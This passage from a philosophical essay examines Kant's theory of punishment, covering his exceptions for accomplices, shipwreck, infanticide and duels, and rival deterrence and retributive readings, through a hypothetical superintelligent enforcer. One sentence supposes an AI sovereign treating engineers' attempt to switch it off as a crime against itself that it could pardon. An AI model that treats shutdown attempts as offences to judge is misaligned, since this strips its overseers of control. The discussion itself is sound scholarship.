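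They would accept fines and ankle monitors for nonviolent thefts, along with public insurance for the victims. They would allow prison for violent offenders, but only while those offenders remained dangerous, with regular reviews, decent work and contact with their families. They would reject the death penalty. Prison would still have to be less attractive than life outside, or people might commit crimes to get in. Intent would still matter, because someone who injures people on purpose is more likely to do it again than someone who had an accident. They would rule out framing innocent people, because a policy of doing so would deter nobody once it was announced.

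One objection is that the equal odds are arbitrary. About one person in 700 is in prison, and people who used the real odds would presumably accept much harsher penalties. Vilhauer replies that when a practice benefits some people at the expense of others, it is fair to imagine oneself equally likely to be in either group.

That may be fair, but it is unclear who counts as being on the other side. Suppose a country of ten million people can prevent 10,000 robberies by jailing 1,000 robbers for a year. If everyone else counts as protected, each person's risk of being robbed falls by about one in a thousand. Someone with equal odds of being a jailed robber or a protected citizen would accept the policy only if being robbed was worse than a thousand years in prison. If only the 10,000 people who would have been robbed count, being robbed would only have to be worse than one year in prison. Fear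 of returning to the state of nature explains why she would want some enforcement, but not how much she would want.

Better prevention would make the choice easier. In the later paper, Vilhauer imagines artificially intelligent drones that gently tire out anyone who starts to commit a crime, and hats that detect the relevant brainwaves and make the wearer sleepy. He warns that such devices would lead to great injustice if the flawed authorities we have now controlled them. Even a perfectly accurate system would have to watch everybody to stop the few people who start to commit crimes.

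Vilhauer sees his proposal as a return to a remark in the first *Critique*, where Kant describes a constitution that gives people the greatest possible freedom under common laws. Kant says that punishments will become rarer as a state approaches this constitution, and he agrees with Plato that perfect institutions would need none (A316–317/B373–374). Vilhauer admits that anyone can hope for this, whatever their theory of punishment, since there would be no new crimes to punish. The theories disagree about crimes already committed. A strict enforcer could help to build Kant's perfect state and still execute the baker once it was finished. People who thought they were as likely to be the baker as one of her neighbours would release her.

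## Cases in which Kant allows a lesser punishment or none

Kant describes four kinds of killer whom a state should not execute, or whom he at least hesitates to execute: accomplices too numerous to kill, a shipwrecked man fighting for a plank, an unmarried mother who kills her newborn, and an officer who kills in a duel. He also lets a sovereign pardon certain offenders, but he never proposes sparing criminals because of doubts about free will. None of his exceptions applies to the baker, who poisoned her partner without accomplices. But Kant gives a reason for each exception, and some of the reasons apply to more people than his examples do.

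### Too many accomplices

Kant says that everyone who commits a murder, orders it or takes part in it must die (6:334). He then imagines a murder with so many accomplices that a state which executed them all would soon have no subjects. It would fall back into the state of nature, which is far worse because it has no public justice at all. He adds that the state should not deaden people's feelings with the spectacle of a slaughterhouse. In such an emergency, the sovereign may take the judge's place and impose a sentence other than death, such as deportation.

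A deported murderer does not go free, because he is sent to a territory abroad where he has none of the rights of a citizen. But Kant says that no public law can provide for this sentence, and that the sovereign must decree it in the individual case as an act of mercy. Elsewhere he says that a sovereign may never act as judge (6:317).

Tunick's example of such a crime is a whole people's plot against a tyrannical king. The exception doesn't cover crimes involving far fewer people. If forty villagers lynch a man, all forty must die, because the state can manage without them. Whether a murderer is executed therefore depends on how many others took part, which has little to do with what he deserves. A conspirator who wanted to avoid execution would also have a reason to recruit as many people as possible.

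Kant can still demand the execution of the last murderer on the island, because the islanders are dissolving their state by choice and executing him first does not hasten its end. Executing the accomplices, however, would itself destroy the state.

### The plank

Kant considers a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another man off a floating plank (6:235–236). Jurists in Kant's day spoke of a right of necessity in such cases. Kant denies that there is one, since the victim had attacked nobody and no emergency can make a wrong lawful. But he also argues that no penal law could threaten the killer with death. Without the plank the man is certain to drown, while a death sentence is uncertain, so the threat could not outweigh his fear of drowning. The killer is therefore guilty, but no court can punish him. In a footnote to a 1793 essay, which Tunick quotes, Kant calls it absurd to threaten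 death to someone who refuses to die voluntarily.

The philosopher Samuel Fleischacker thinks the impossibility of deterring the man does not morally justify sparing him. Tunick replies that a judge who lets him go makes no mistake, because the killing breaks no penal law. Kant says that no such penal law can exist, which supports Tunick about the verdict, but his wording also treats the deed as a wrong, which supports Fleischacker. Kant accuses jurists of confusion for inferring from the missing penalty that the man had a right to push.

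Kant's reason is hard to confine to shipwrecks. A man who steals bread because he will otherwise starve faces penal labour at worst, so the law's threat is even weaker against him. The same reasoning covers a prisoner whose captors will shoot him unless he shoots someone else. The threat of death also fails to deter a murderer who wants to die, though Kant surely did not mean to let him go unpunished. Presumably he means that a threat is pointless only where it would fail to deter anyone with an ordinary fear of death.

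A superintelligence that caught every killer would weaken Kant's argument for not punishing a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another off a plank, because execution would then be as certain as drowning. The man might still push, since he would live longer if he were tried and executed than if he drowned at once. But Kant's contrast between a certain evil and an uncertain one would no longer hold, and a strict enforcer could argue that the man was therefore no longer immune from punishment.

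### The mother and the officer

According to Timmermann (2022), in *The Quandary of Infanticide in Kant's 'Doctrine of Right'*, most of the women Kant had in mind were labourers or came from the lower classes, and the father had often promised marriage. They could not raise the child openly or give it up for adoption, and many children died in foundling homes. There were only 220 to 300 official cases of infanticide a year in the Holy Roman Empire. Executions were also few, and Govedarica (2025), in *The Problem of Infanticide in The Metaphysics of Morals*, cites research that attributes nearly half of those in eighteenth-century Prussia to infanticide. Until the middle of the century, some German territories occasionally drowned the mother in a sack with a dog, a cat or a snake.

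Kant discusses the mother who kills her illegitimate child together with the officer who kills in a duel because he thinks both kill for honour (6:335–337). No law can remove the mother's shame, or the suspicion of cowardice that falls on an officer who ignores an insult. Frederick the Great had argued in a 1749 treatise, which Timmermann quotes, that an insulted officer who obeyed the law against duelling would have to leave his corps in disgrace, and that no army in Europe would take him. Kant says that both killers seem to be in the state of nature, and that the state may punish them but not with death.

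Kant adds that the officer's duel is public and that both men consent to it, however unwillingly. A newborn cannot consent, so Kant needs a different argument for the mother's case. He argues that her child, born outside marriage, is outside the law and therefore outside its protection. In his view, the child has crept into the commonwealth like contraband goods, so the commonwealth can ignore its existence and its destruction.

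This argument is repellent because it makes a baby's right not to be killed depend on whether its parents were married, and because it compares a person with smuggled merchandise. It also contradicts other parts of the same book. Kant says that everyone has an innate right to freedom by being human, and that people are beyond reproach until they do something that affects the rights of others (6:237–238). A newborn is human and has done nothing of that kind. Kant also lets the state make people pay to keep alive children whose parents have abandoned them out of poverty or shame, because the state cannot knowingly let them perish (6:326–327).

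Timmermann and Govedarica conclude that Kant is setting out the contraband argument as a view he attributes to Beccaria, not as his own. They think he never proposes a milder sentence for the mother. Most interpreters think he does, on the ground that the killing is not murder. Varden and others take a middle position, that the mother should escape execution only until social attitudes improve.

The end of the passage supports Timmermann and Govedarica's reading. Kant says there that the categorical imperative of penal justice remains in force, so anyone who unlawfully kills another must die. He blames "barbarous and undeveloped" legislation for the people's view that this sentence is unjust. Timmermann infers that Kant wanted to reform the laws that made these women desperate, and expected attitudes to change as a result. Duelling ended in Germany in roughly this way, once the regular courts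 dealt with matters of honour. But Kant does not name Beccaria in the passage. He introduces the claim about the state of nature with "it seems", then states the contraband argument without any such qualifier. Attributing that argument to Beccaria is a reasonable and charitable guess.

If the guess is right, the child regains its rights, and the state executes a mother whose predicament Kant blames partly on the state's own laws. If the guess is wrong and Kant does want leniency, his appeal to honour would still exclude a woman who killed her baby because she could not feed it. Timmermann notes that Kant adopted the poets' picture of a woman defending her virtue, when many of the real women faced destitution.

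### Pardons

Kant would not let a ruler pardon the mother out of pity. He calls pardoning the most delicate of a sovereign's rights, because a sovereign can use it to show his majesty and do great wrong at the same time (6:337). A sovereign may not reduce or cancel the punishment for crimes that subjects commit against each other, since leaving them unpunished would be the greatest wrong to his subjects. He may pardon only wrongs against himself, such as treason, and only if doing so would not endanger the people. George II could therefore have spared Lord Balmerino, but not a Highlander who had murdered his neighbour.

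This is one of the few places where Kant says whom an unpunished crime wrongs. *Kant on the Role of the Retributive Outlook* (2011), an article in the *Review of Politics*, interprets a note to the *Groundwork* in a similar way, as implying that punishment is a strict duty to others. Kant's talk of blood guilt implies that the islanders cannot release their murderer, even by unanimous vote. If the state owes punishment to its citizens, then this debt is unusual, because people can usually waive what others owe them.

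A superintelligence that held the sovereign's office could pardon engineers who had tried to switch it off, because their crime was against the sovereign. Kant's rule does not allow pardons for crimes by subjects against each other, so it could not pardon the baker or normally reduce the sentences of a murderer's accomplices. Deporting the accomplices lightens their penalty and so breaks the rule, and only the emergency excuses it.

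### Whether the exceptions fit the duty

Tunick thinks these cases are mostly consistent with Kant's duty to punish. The duty applies only to crimes, and on his reading a state should not treat an act as a crime if no threat of punishment could deter it. The man on the plank, the mother who commits infanticide and the officer who duels have therefore done wrong without committing a crime in the legal sense, so the duty does not apply to them. But Kant introduces infanticide and the duel as two crimes that deserve death, which is a difficulty for this reading. Timmermann and Govedarica avoid the difficulty because they don't read the mother's case as an exception.

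The accomplices have committed a crime, but Scheid thinks Kant lets outside considerations override desert here because strict punishment would defeat the purpose of having a legal system. Yost's account leaves less room for this, since he holds that the duty to punish is categorical and only another categorical requirement, never usefulness, could limit it. But Kant's duty to live under public law is such a requirement. Yost derives the duty to punish from it, so the duty to punish can hardly oblige a state to destroy public law.

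Kant's general view of conflicting duties supports this solution. He says that duties can never conflict, but *grounds* of duty can, and then the stronger ground prevails (Kant, 6:224). The accomplices' guilt is a ground for executing them, and the survival of public law is a stronger ground for not executing them. The sovereign who deports them therefore violates no duty, because he had no duty to execute them.

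This explains Kant's worry about losing all the subjects, but not his worry about the slaughterhouse. Dulling people's feelings is a bad effect of punishment, and at 6:331 Kant condemns anyone who reduces a sentence because of its effects. In Hastie's translation, Kant even stresses the second worry, saying that the state should "above all" avoid such a spectacle.

Other readers doubt that Kant's remarks on punishment can all be made consistent. The legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, whom Tunick quotes, wonders whether Kant left more than a random set of remarks on the subject. Tunick himself ends by saying that if deterrence decides which acts are crimes, it is hard to see why justice should require punishing every criminal exactly as he deserves. *Kant on the Role of the Retributive Outlook* concludes that Kant's arguments for retribution leave serious difficulties unresolved. It takes retribution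 to be mainly about the offender's moral worth, which makes the plank case the most awkward, because Kant calls the man guilty and still leaves him unpunished.

Kant departs from strict retributivism at 6:334, where he accepts danger to the state as a reason for a lesser punishment. The departure is small, because it protects the courts that make lawful punishment possible. The case of the shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself is harder to reconcile with the duty to punish. Punishing that man would not endanger any state, and the only reason Kant gives for sparing him is that the threat of punishment would not have deterred him.

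### A world with very many murderers

An enforcer that accepted Kant's duty as he states it would also accept the exception for accomplices. As things stand, that exception would save hardly anyone, because no state would run out of subjects. On the middle estimate of one murderer in 730 people, a country of ten million would lose roughly 13,700 people to the executions. Kant's exception concerns accomplices in a single crime, but it should also apply to people who committed separate murders, because a state that executed all its people would be left without subjects in either case.

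Kant's remark about the slaughterhouse is a better argument for sparing the condemned, since 31,000 executions a day would be the spectacle he feared. The enforcer might reply that it could carry out the executions in private, but the families and neighbours of the dead would still know about them.

Suppose that 1.2 million of a country's two million adults had taken part in a massacre. A human government that executed them all would lose most of its judges, farmers and nurses, and the survivors might well end up in the state of nature. Kant would let the sovereign deport the guilty instead of executing them. A superintelligence could run the farms and hospitals itself and keep the 800,000 innocent adults under public law, so the collapse that excuses the human government would not happen. In *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to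 *Perpetual Peace*, Kant repeats the old rule that nobody has a duty to do more than he can. That rule gives the superintelligence less of an excuse than a weak state, because the superintelligence can do more.

The exception binds the enforcer even though, unlike a king, it does not need human subjects to pay taxes or serve in an army. Kant's stated fear is the loss of public justice, not of revenue, and in an empty country the law would have nobody to protect, even if the enforcer's machines were still running. The exception requires only that enough people remain to live together under law, and Kant does not say how many that is.

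Deportation would also be difficult for an enforcer that governed the whole world, because there would be no foreign country to send the murderers to. It would have to set aside a territory for them. If it were only an appointed judge, it could not order deportation itself, since Kant reserves that decision for the sovereign. A human legislature with sovereign power might declare an emergency and spare the 1.2 million. The enforcer could object that with its help there was no emergency, and that the decree was an unlawful pardon. But if it accepted Kant's division of powers, it would have to comply.

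### Let justice reign

In the same appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant defends the Latin saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "let justice be done, though the world perish". He renders it more mildly in German, writing that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perish because of it (8:378). He adds that having fewer bad people in it will not end the world.

Kant warns that the saying does not permit anyone to press his own rights with the utmost severity. He takes it to oblige rulers not to deny or reduce anyone's right out of dislike for him or pity for somebody else. He is attacking politicians who bend the law when it suits them, so by itself the saying is weak support for mass executions. The support is stronger if we add his claim that leaving crimes unpunished wrongs the other subjects, because a ruler who spared murderers out of pity would then be reducing everyone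 else's rights.

The saying is consistent with the exception for accomplices as long as plenty of honest people remain, because the rogues can then die without ending the state. The two conflict when nearly everyone is guilty. In the passage on accomplices, which is later and more specific, Kant tells the sovereign to stop the executions. But even if every adult in a country were guilty, the small children would not be. An enforcer able to bring up the orphans could execute all their parents and claim to have followed both the saying and the exception, since the rogues would be gone and the state would still have subjects.

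## Readings that give deterrence or protection a larger role

Kant exempts the man on the plank from punishment because no threat could have stopped him, which is odd if deterrence has no part in making punishment just. Many interpreters conclude that deterrence, or the protection of rights, matters more in Kant's theory than the strict reading allows. Some of these readings would still have the baker executed, and others would leave her alone.

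### What Kant told his students

The best evidence for reading Kant as a deterrence theorist comes from notes on his 1784 ethics lectures. He divides punishments into deterrent ones, which aim to prevent an evil, and retributive ones, which are imposed because the evil has happened. He says that "all the punishments of princes and governments are pragmatic", meant to correct the offender or to make an example of him (27:286). Retributive punishment belongs to a being who punishes by moral standards, presumably God. Tunick takes this to show that Kant separated law from morality and held that the state punishes to prevent crime. Jacobsen reports that Brooks similarly calls Kant a retributivist in ethics and a consequentialist in law.

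The passage is ambiguous. Vilhauer points out that Kant also assigns punishments there to either the justice or the prudence of the *lawgiver*, which suggests that lawgivers have some role in retribution too. The notes also predate the Doctrine of Right by thirteen years, and Kant seems to have changed his mind. In the Vigilantius notes of 1793–94, he objects that a man flogged so that his cries will frighten others is merely a means, "whether guilty or not" (27:553).

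The appendix of 1798 again contrasts punitive justice, which looks back to the crime and rests on a moral argument, with punitive prudence, which looks forward and is "merely pragmatic" (6:363). Mañalich (2018), in *Respeto y retribución*, follows the legal scholar Joachim Hruschka in holding that "moral" here is opposed to "physical" and so includes right. This counts against a deterrent reading on which "moral" means ethics and the law is left to prudence. The lecture is therefore good evidence of what Kant thought in the 1780s, but not of the view he published later.

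### Deterrence in the threat, desert in the sentence

Byrd (1989) thinks the conflict disappears once we separate two stages of punishment. Before anyone has committed a crime, the law threatens everyone with punishment to counteract the human drive to violate other people's rights. After a crime, a court carries out the threat, and retributive justice limits what it may do to the offender. For example, a statute sets five years for robbery to discourage robbers, but the judge gives Alfred five years because he committed a robbery. According to Tunick, Byrd also shows that the threat doesn't use anyone merely as a means, because it singles no one out and restricts only people who are considering a crime.

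Byrd relies on Kant's plank example, where he says that a penal law could not have "the effect intended". In later work with Hruschka, she adds that criminal law exists to protect citizens' rights. Mañalich replies that a retributivist can accept this purpose. On this view, the law against murder protects lives, and the law that fixes the penalty upholds the authority of that prohibition, whether or not the penalty deters anyone.

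He also uses the plank case against her. A threat's deterrent force depends on the penalty's severity and likelihood. If the penalty may only equal the crime, and some criminals escape, the threat will always be weaker than the temptation. A legislature that wanted to deter would have to threaten more than Kant permits. But this argument assumes that a criminal gains as much as his victim loses, which is rare outside cases like the plank. Someone who kills a stranger for 200 euros, for example, risks his own life for a much smaller gain. Equal penalties can therefore deter many crimes, though Kant cannot guarantee that they will deter enough.

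Byrd's reading has more difficulty explaining the duty to punish. If retribution only limits the sentence, it determines what a court may do to a guilty man, but in Kant's island example his guilt is the reason the people must punish him. The jurist Paul Johann Anselm Feuerbach, who developed a theory of deterrence soon after Kant, held that the state punishes to show that its threats are serious. Mañalich reports Hruschka's finding that Kant gives the judge no such purpose. The judge applies the law to the deed and pronounces the sentence that follows.

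Tunick accepts that Kant's state has a duty to punish, but he thinks the practice of punishment exists for the sake of ordered liberty. On his reading, the state has courts and prisons to deter crime and, secondarily, to get people into the habit of behaving well. Once it has them, it must punish all the guilty, only the guilty, and exactly as much as they deserve. Tunick concludes that Kant is a retributivist about sentences but not about why we have punishment at all.

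Tunick fits the plank into this account by saying that an act no threat could deter is not a legal crime. But the threat has failed to deter every crime that reaches a court. *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?* asks how the plank differs from these ordinary failures and leaves the question open. Tunick needs an answer, presumably that no threat could deter an ordinary person on the plank. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant also calls it absurd to treat the punishment as the reason for calling an act a crime (5:37–38). That passage concerns morality in general, but it fits poorly with a test of criminality that depends on what penalties can achieve.

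Campbell finds a similar difficulty in newer mixed theories. Sarah Holtman, for example, wants punishment to acknowledge the victim's loss, respect the criminal, deter future crimes, and allow for states of mind that made the criminal impossible to deter. If respecting a criminal means punishing him as the author of his deed, then a court that excuses the man on the plank treats his act as if it were not really his. But if the court punishes him, it ignores Kant's reason for sparing him. To solve this, Campbell adopts the philosopher Onora O'Neill's requirement that people must be able to follow a law addressed to them. This would explain the excuse without denying that the man acted, but it makes the duty to punish depend on more than guilt.

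### Hegel's dog

G. W. F. Hegel objected in 1820 to any theory that bases punishment on threats. He was writing about Feuerbach, but the objection applies equally to Byrd's Kant. Hegel says that a threat assumes a man is not free and tries to control him through the idea of something bad. It treats him like a dog threatened with a stick. He adds that a threat may even provoke a man to prove his freedom by defying it.

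In *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?*, Moran and Timmermann reply that a citizen, unlike a dog, can also obey because the law is right. To her, the law is therefore more than a list of penalties, and she can tell a foolish act from a wrong one. Someone who breaks a law in conscientious protest and accepts the penalty does not think she has miscalculated.

This is a good defence of punishing a thief, since she could have refrained from stealing for a reason unrelated to the threat of punishment. It less clearly answers Hegel's complaint about the threat itself, which still works on her fear, whatever other motives she has. Byrd's observation helps, because the threat puts no pressure on someone who was never going to steal. Together, these replies make threats defensible as a backup for people who can also act from duty. They therefore rely on the same freedom that no court can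 observe, and a deterrence theorist who doubts that freedom will need a different answer to Hegel.

### Freedom under law

Arthur Ripstein, in *Force and Freedom* (2009), tries to derive both deterrence and retribution from Kant's idea of equal freedom. On his account, a criminal not only injures a victim but also acts as though public law did not bind him, and punishment denies him that exemption. By threatening punishment, the state declares in advance that the law will prevail, and by punishing, it makes this true. A Jotwell review of the book stresses that, for Kant, force is part of what freedom consists in, not a regrettable cost of protecting it. When the law stops an assailant, it takes away nothing he had a right to.

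This reading explains why a state cannot ignore a convicted murderer. It explains less well how severe a punishment should be, because a conviction, an order to pay compensation and a year in prison would also show a thief that the law applies to him. It also barely covers restoring the victim's standing or bringing the offender back into ordinary life, which one might expect from a theory about equal citizens.

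Thomas Hill defends a mixed view close to Byrd's, in which the protection of freedom explains why we punish, and retributive rules govern sentencing. He separates this view from Kant's conclusion that murderers must be executed. Yost lists him among the critics who think the death penalty conflicts with Kant's basic principles, or at least does not follow from them. Vilhauer objects that protecting freedom is as much a reason to build ticklebots as to build prisons, so it cannot explain why the state should *punish*.

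In *Punishment*, Wood (2012) rejects the attempt to soften Kant's text. He thinks the common view of Kant as a retributivist is "obviously correct", but asks whether Kant's convictions follow from Kant's principles. Jacobsen reports that Wood finds the justification of coercion much better grounded than the retributivism. Mañalich notes the awkward result that Kant's principles suit a theory like Byrd's while his words rule it out. Wood is the most candid of these readers, but he gives up on finding one consistent Kant. The argument from coercion also has to justify locking up someone who is no longer a threat to anybody.

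Others would replace Kant's retributivism altogether. *A Kantian critique of Kant's theory of punishment* criticizes both halves of the mixed theories. It proposes that punishment should deter and rehabilitate the individual offender, and argues that Kant's attack on utilitarianism does not affect this proposal. But Kant says at 6:331 that a court may not punish a man merely for some good "for the criminal himself". A dissertation, *A New Reading of Kant's Theory of Punishment*, argues that a state which responds to moral desert is wholly incompatible with Kant's principles, and proposes "Kantian Protective Deterrence" instead. *Kantianism, Consequentialism and Deterrence* maintains that the formula of humanity, correctly interpreted, allows punishment that aims to deter. These are proposals about what a Kantian should believe, and most of what Kant wrote on punishment counts against reading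 them as accounts of his own view.

### Three principles

Vilhauer reads the mature Kant as holding three independent principles. The first gives the authorities a duty to protect people's freedom by permissible means. The second requires them to punish all and only those who deserve it, with a penalty equal to the crime. The third requires respect for persons, which rules out torture and mutilation.

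Vilhauer separates the first two because the aim of protecting freedom does not determine how much force is permissible. If a thief is taking my apple, I may press his fingers until he lets go. But suppose he is strong and stubborn, though not violent, and I can keep the apple only by killing him. Killing him would hinder a hindrance to my freedom, but that plainly does not make it right. Kant may have hoped for guidance from his comparison between reciprocal coercion and the equality of action and reaction in physics (6:232). Vilhauer answers that the equal forces two rocks exert on each other when they collide do nothing to justify an eye for an eye.

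In this reading, retribution explains why a criminal deserves to suffer. It also explains why he loses his equal standing to coerce others, so the state may use his punishment to deter crime. Protection explains only why punishing him is the state's concern. The duty to punish remains in full, so a state that had prevented every future crime would still have to punish past ones.

The reading fits 6:331 better than Byrd's, because guilt gives the court a duty to punish as well as a permission. Its weak point is the plank case. The man has killed an innocent person, so the second principle seems to demand his death even if the penalty would protect no one. Vilhauer concedes that some of Kant's remarks are probably just inconsistent because Kant was inattentive to detail.

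### The case for the strict reading

Shell (2011), in *Kant on Punishment*, calls Kant's theory "unabashedly retributive" and contrasts it with those of Hobbes, Locke, Bentham and Mill, who all wanted punishment to serve some future good. Kant's wording supports her. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he says that every punishment must first contain justice, "and this constitutes what is essential in this concept" (5:37). The punisher may also have a kind purpose, but the offender has no claim to it. In the appendix of 1798, written after critics had attacked his rule of equality, Kant repeated that the *ius talionis* is always, by its form, the principle of the right to punish, when he could easily have said that he had only meant to limit deterrence.

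Mañalich also argues from Kant's definition of a categorical imperative, which represents an action as necessary in itself, without reference to any end. If the penal law is a categorical imperative, it makes imposing the penalty necessary in itself. The court therefore may not ask whether Alfred's sentence will achieve what the legislature hoped to achieve by threatening robbers.

Kant's island example also seems less strange on this reading. Hruschka, whom Mañalich follows, notes that a court has already sentenced the murderer and only the execution remains. Dictionaries of the period suggest that "blood guilt" was an ordinary term for the position of someone who let a criminal escape a deserved death sentence. The islanders are also still a people under their own laws when they decide whether to execute him.

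Defenders of the strict reading can even base it on respect for persons. Margaret Falls, on whom Mañalich draws, thinks that all people deserve, just by being persons, to be held responsible for what they do. If private individuals did this for serious crimes, people could not know what reaction their choices would bring, so the state must do it under published laws. Criminals' deeds then determine what further treatment they have earned. But Falls thinks the same respect rules out any penalty that stops criminals from answering as moral agents, including death. Her argument therefore supports the duty to punish better than it supports the execution, and anyone who uses it still has to show that holding people responsible requires making them suffer.

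Pickering (2020), in *Against the Hybrid Interpretation of Kant's Theory of Punishment*, concludes that interpreters should abandon the hybrid reading. He finds weak evidence for its deterrent half and none for its retributive half, presumably because Kant never describes retribution as merely a limit on deterrence. Pickering seems right about most of the published text, and only the plank case clearly conflicts with his view. But Kant's principles may not require what Kant wrote, and Wood has the better case on that question.

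### Two tests

An enforcer's designers would need to know what each reading requires in practice. The table shows whether, on each reading, the island murderer must still die, and what an enforcer would have left to punish if it could prevent nearly all crime. Most of the answers are inferences, especially in the last column.

| Reading | Must the island murderer die? | What is left to punish? |
|---|---|---|
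| Strict (Shell, Pickering) | Yes | Every past crime and every new one that gets through |
| Byrd | Yes, to uphold respect for rights elsewhere | Crimes committed under an earlier threat, if the state must keep its threats |
| Tunick | Yes, because the practice must treat all the guilty alike | The same as on the strict reading, until the state ends the practice |
| Ripstein | He must be punished, but death needs a further argument | Past and new crimes, since each still defies public law |
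| Hill | By Kant's rules, yes; by his basic principles, probably not | Past and new crimes while the practice lasts, but perhaps without executions |
| Wood | Kant says so, but his principles do not require it | Only what the protection of freedom still needs |
| Vilhauer on the mature Kant | Yes | The same as on the strict reading |
| Protective deterrence and rehabilitation | No, unless he is dangerous and nothing milder would work | Very little, and perhaps nothing |

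The readings differ more in the second test than in the first. If the enforcer prevented 99.9% of murders, there would be only about 320 new murderers a year instead of 320,000, but a strict enforcer would still have to punish the 11.3 million murderers already living. On a purely protective reading, it could leave nearly all of them alone, because its machines would stop them if they tried to kill again.

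On Byrd's and Tunick's readings, a lot depends on when the law changes. A legislature that no longer needed threats could repeal its penalties, but the baker killed her partner while a threat was in force. She must still be punished if the state has to carry out what it threatened at the time, but she goes free if the practice can end once its purpose has lapsed. Neither author settles this. In Kant's island example, the sentence still stands even though the laws are about to lapse, which suggests that repeal would not help her.

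### Stopping crimes instead of punishing them

Ticklebots suit any reading on which force is just because it protects freedom. If a would-be poisoner collapses laughing before she reaches the cup, she loses nothing she had a right to, and her partner lives. Vilhauer adds that someone who thought she might commit a crime would rationally prefer being stopped by a machine to being punished afterwards. Errors would also do little harm. If a machine mistook a man unlocking his own bicycle for a thief, he would be owed an apology, whereas a court can do nothing for a man it has wrongly executed.

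A strict enforcer could use the same machines, since Kant does not object to preventing crime. The machines would reduce the number of people who deserve punishment, but this enforcer would still have to punish anyone who already deserves it. The reduction might be small, because the woman who reached for the cup has attempted murder, and Kant left it unclear what an attempt deserves. The enforcer would have to settle that question before it could tell whether the machines had led to fewer trials or more.

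Prevention also limits freedom, even if the machines never make mistakes, because they have to watch everybody and whoever controls them can decide to prevent something else. Vilhauer warns that if we relied entirely on today's preventive methods, we would need blanket surveillance and militarized police, and would protect ourselves by "making the whole world a prison". People who could move about only as long as the machines' owner approved would not be free in Kant's sense, even if the machines rarely intervened.

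Another problem would remain even if the enforcer's owner were perfectly just. Marcus Willaschek, whom *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?* quotes, says that a legal "ought" would not apply to people under a perfect legal system, because the system would force them to obey anyway. Moran and Timmermann answer that we do not live in such a system, but an enforcer with enough ticklebots could bring us close to one. An honest shopkeeper would be no less honest with a ticklebot in the corner, but she could no longer break a bad law. Suppose the legislature makes it a crime to shelter refugees. If she faced only the threat of prison, she could still hide a family in her cellar and accept the consequences, but a ticklebot would stop her at the cellar door.

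Hegel thought that a threat treats a man like a dog shown a stick, but he also saw that a man can defy it. A ticklebot is more like a leash, because a man cannot defy it in this way. On a protective reading consistent with Kant's idea of freedom, the machines could therefore stop only clear attacks on other people's rights, such as poisoning, and some laws would be enforceable only by courts. Some crimes would still happen, and the state would still need to justify punishing the people who committed them.
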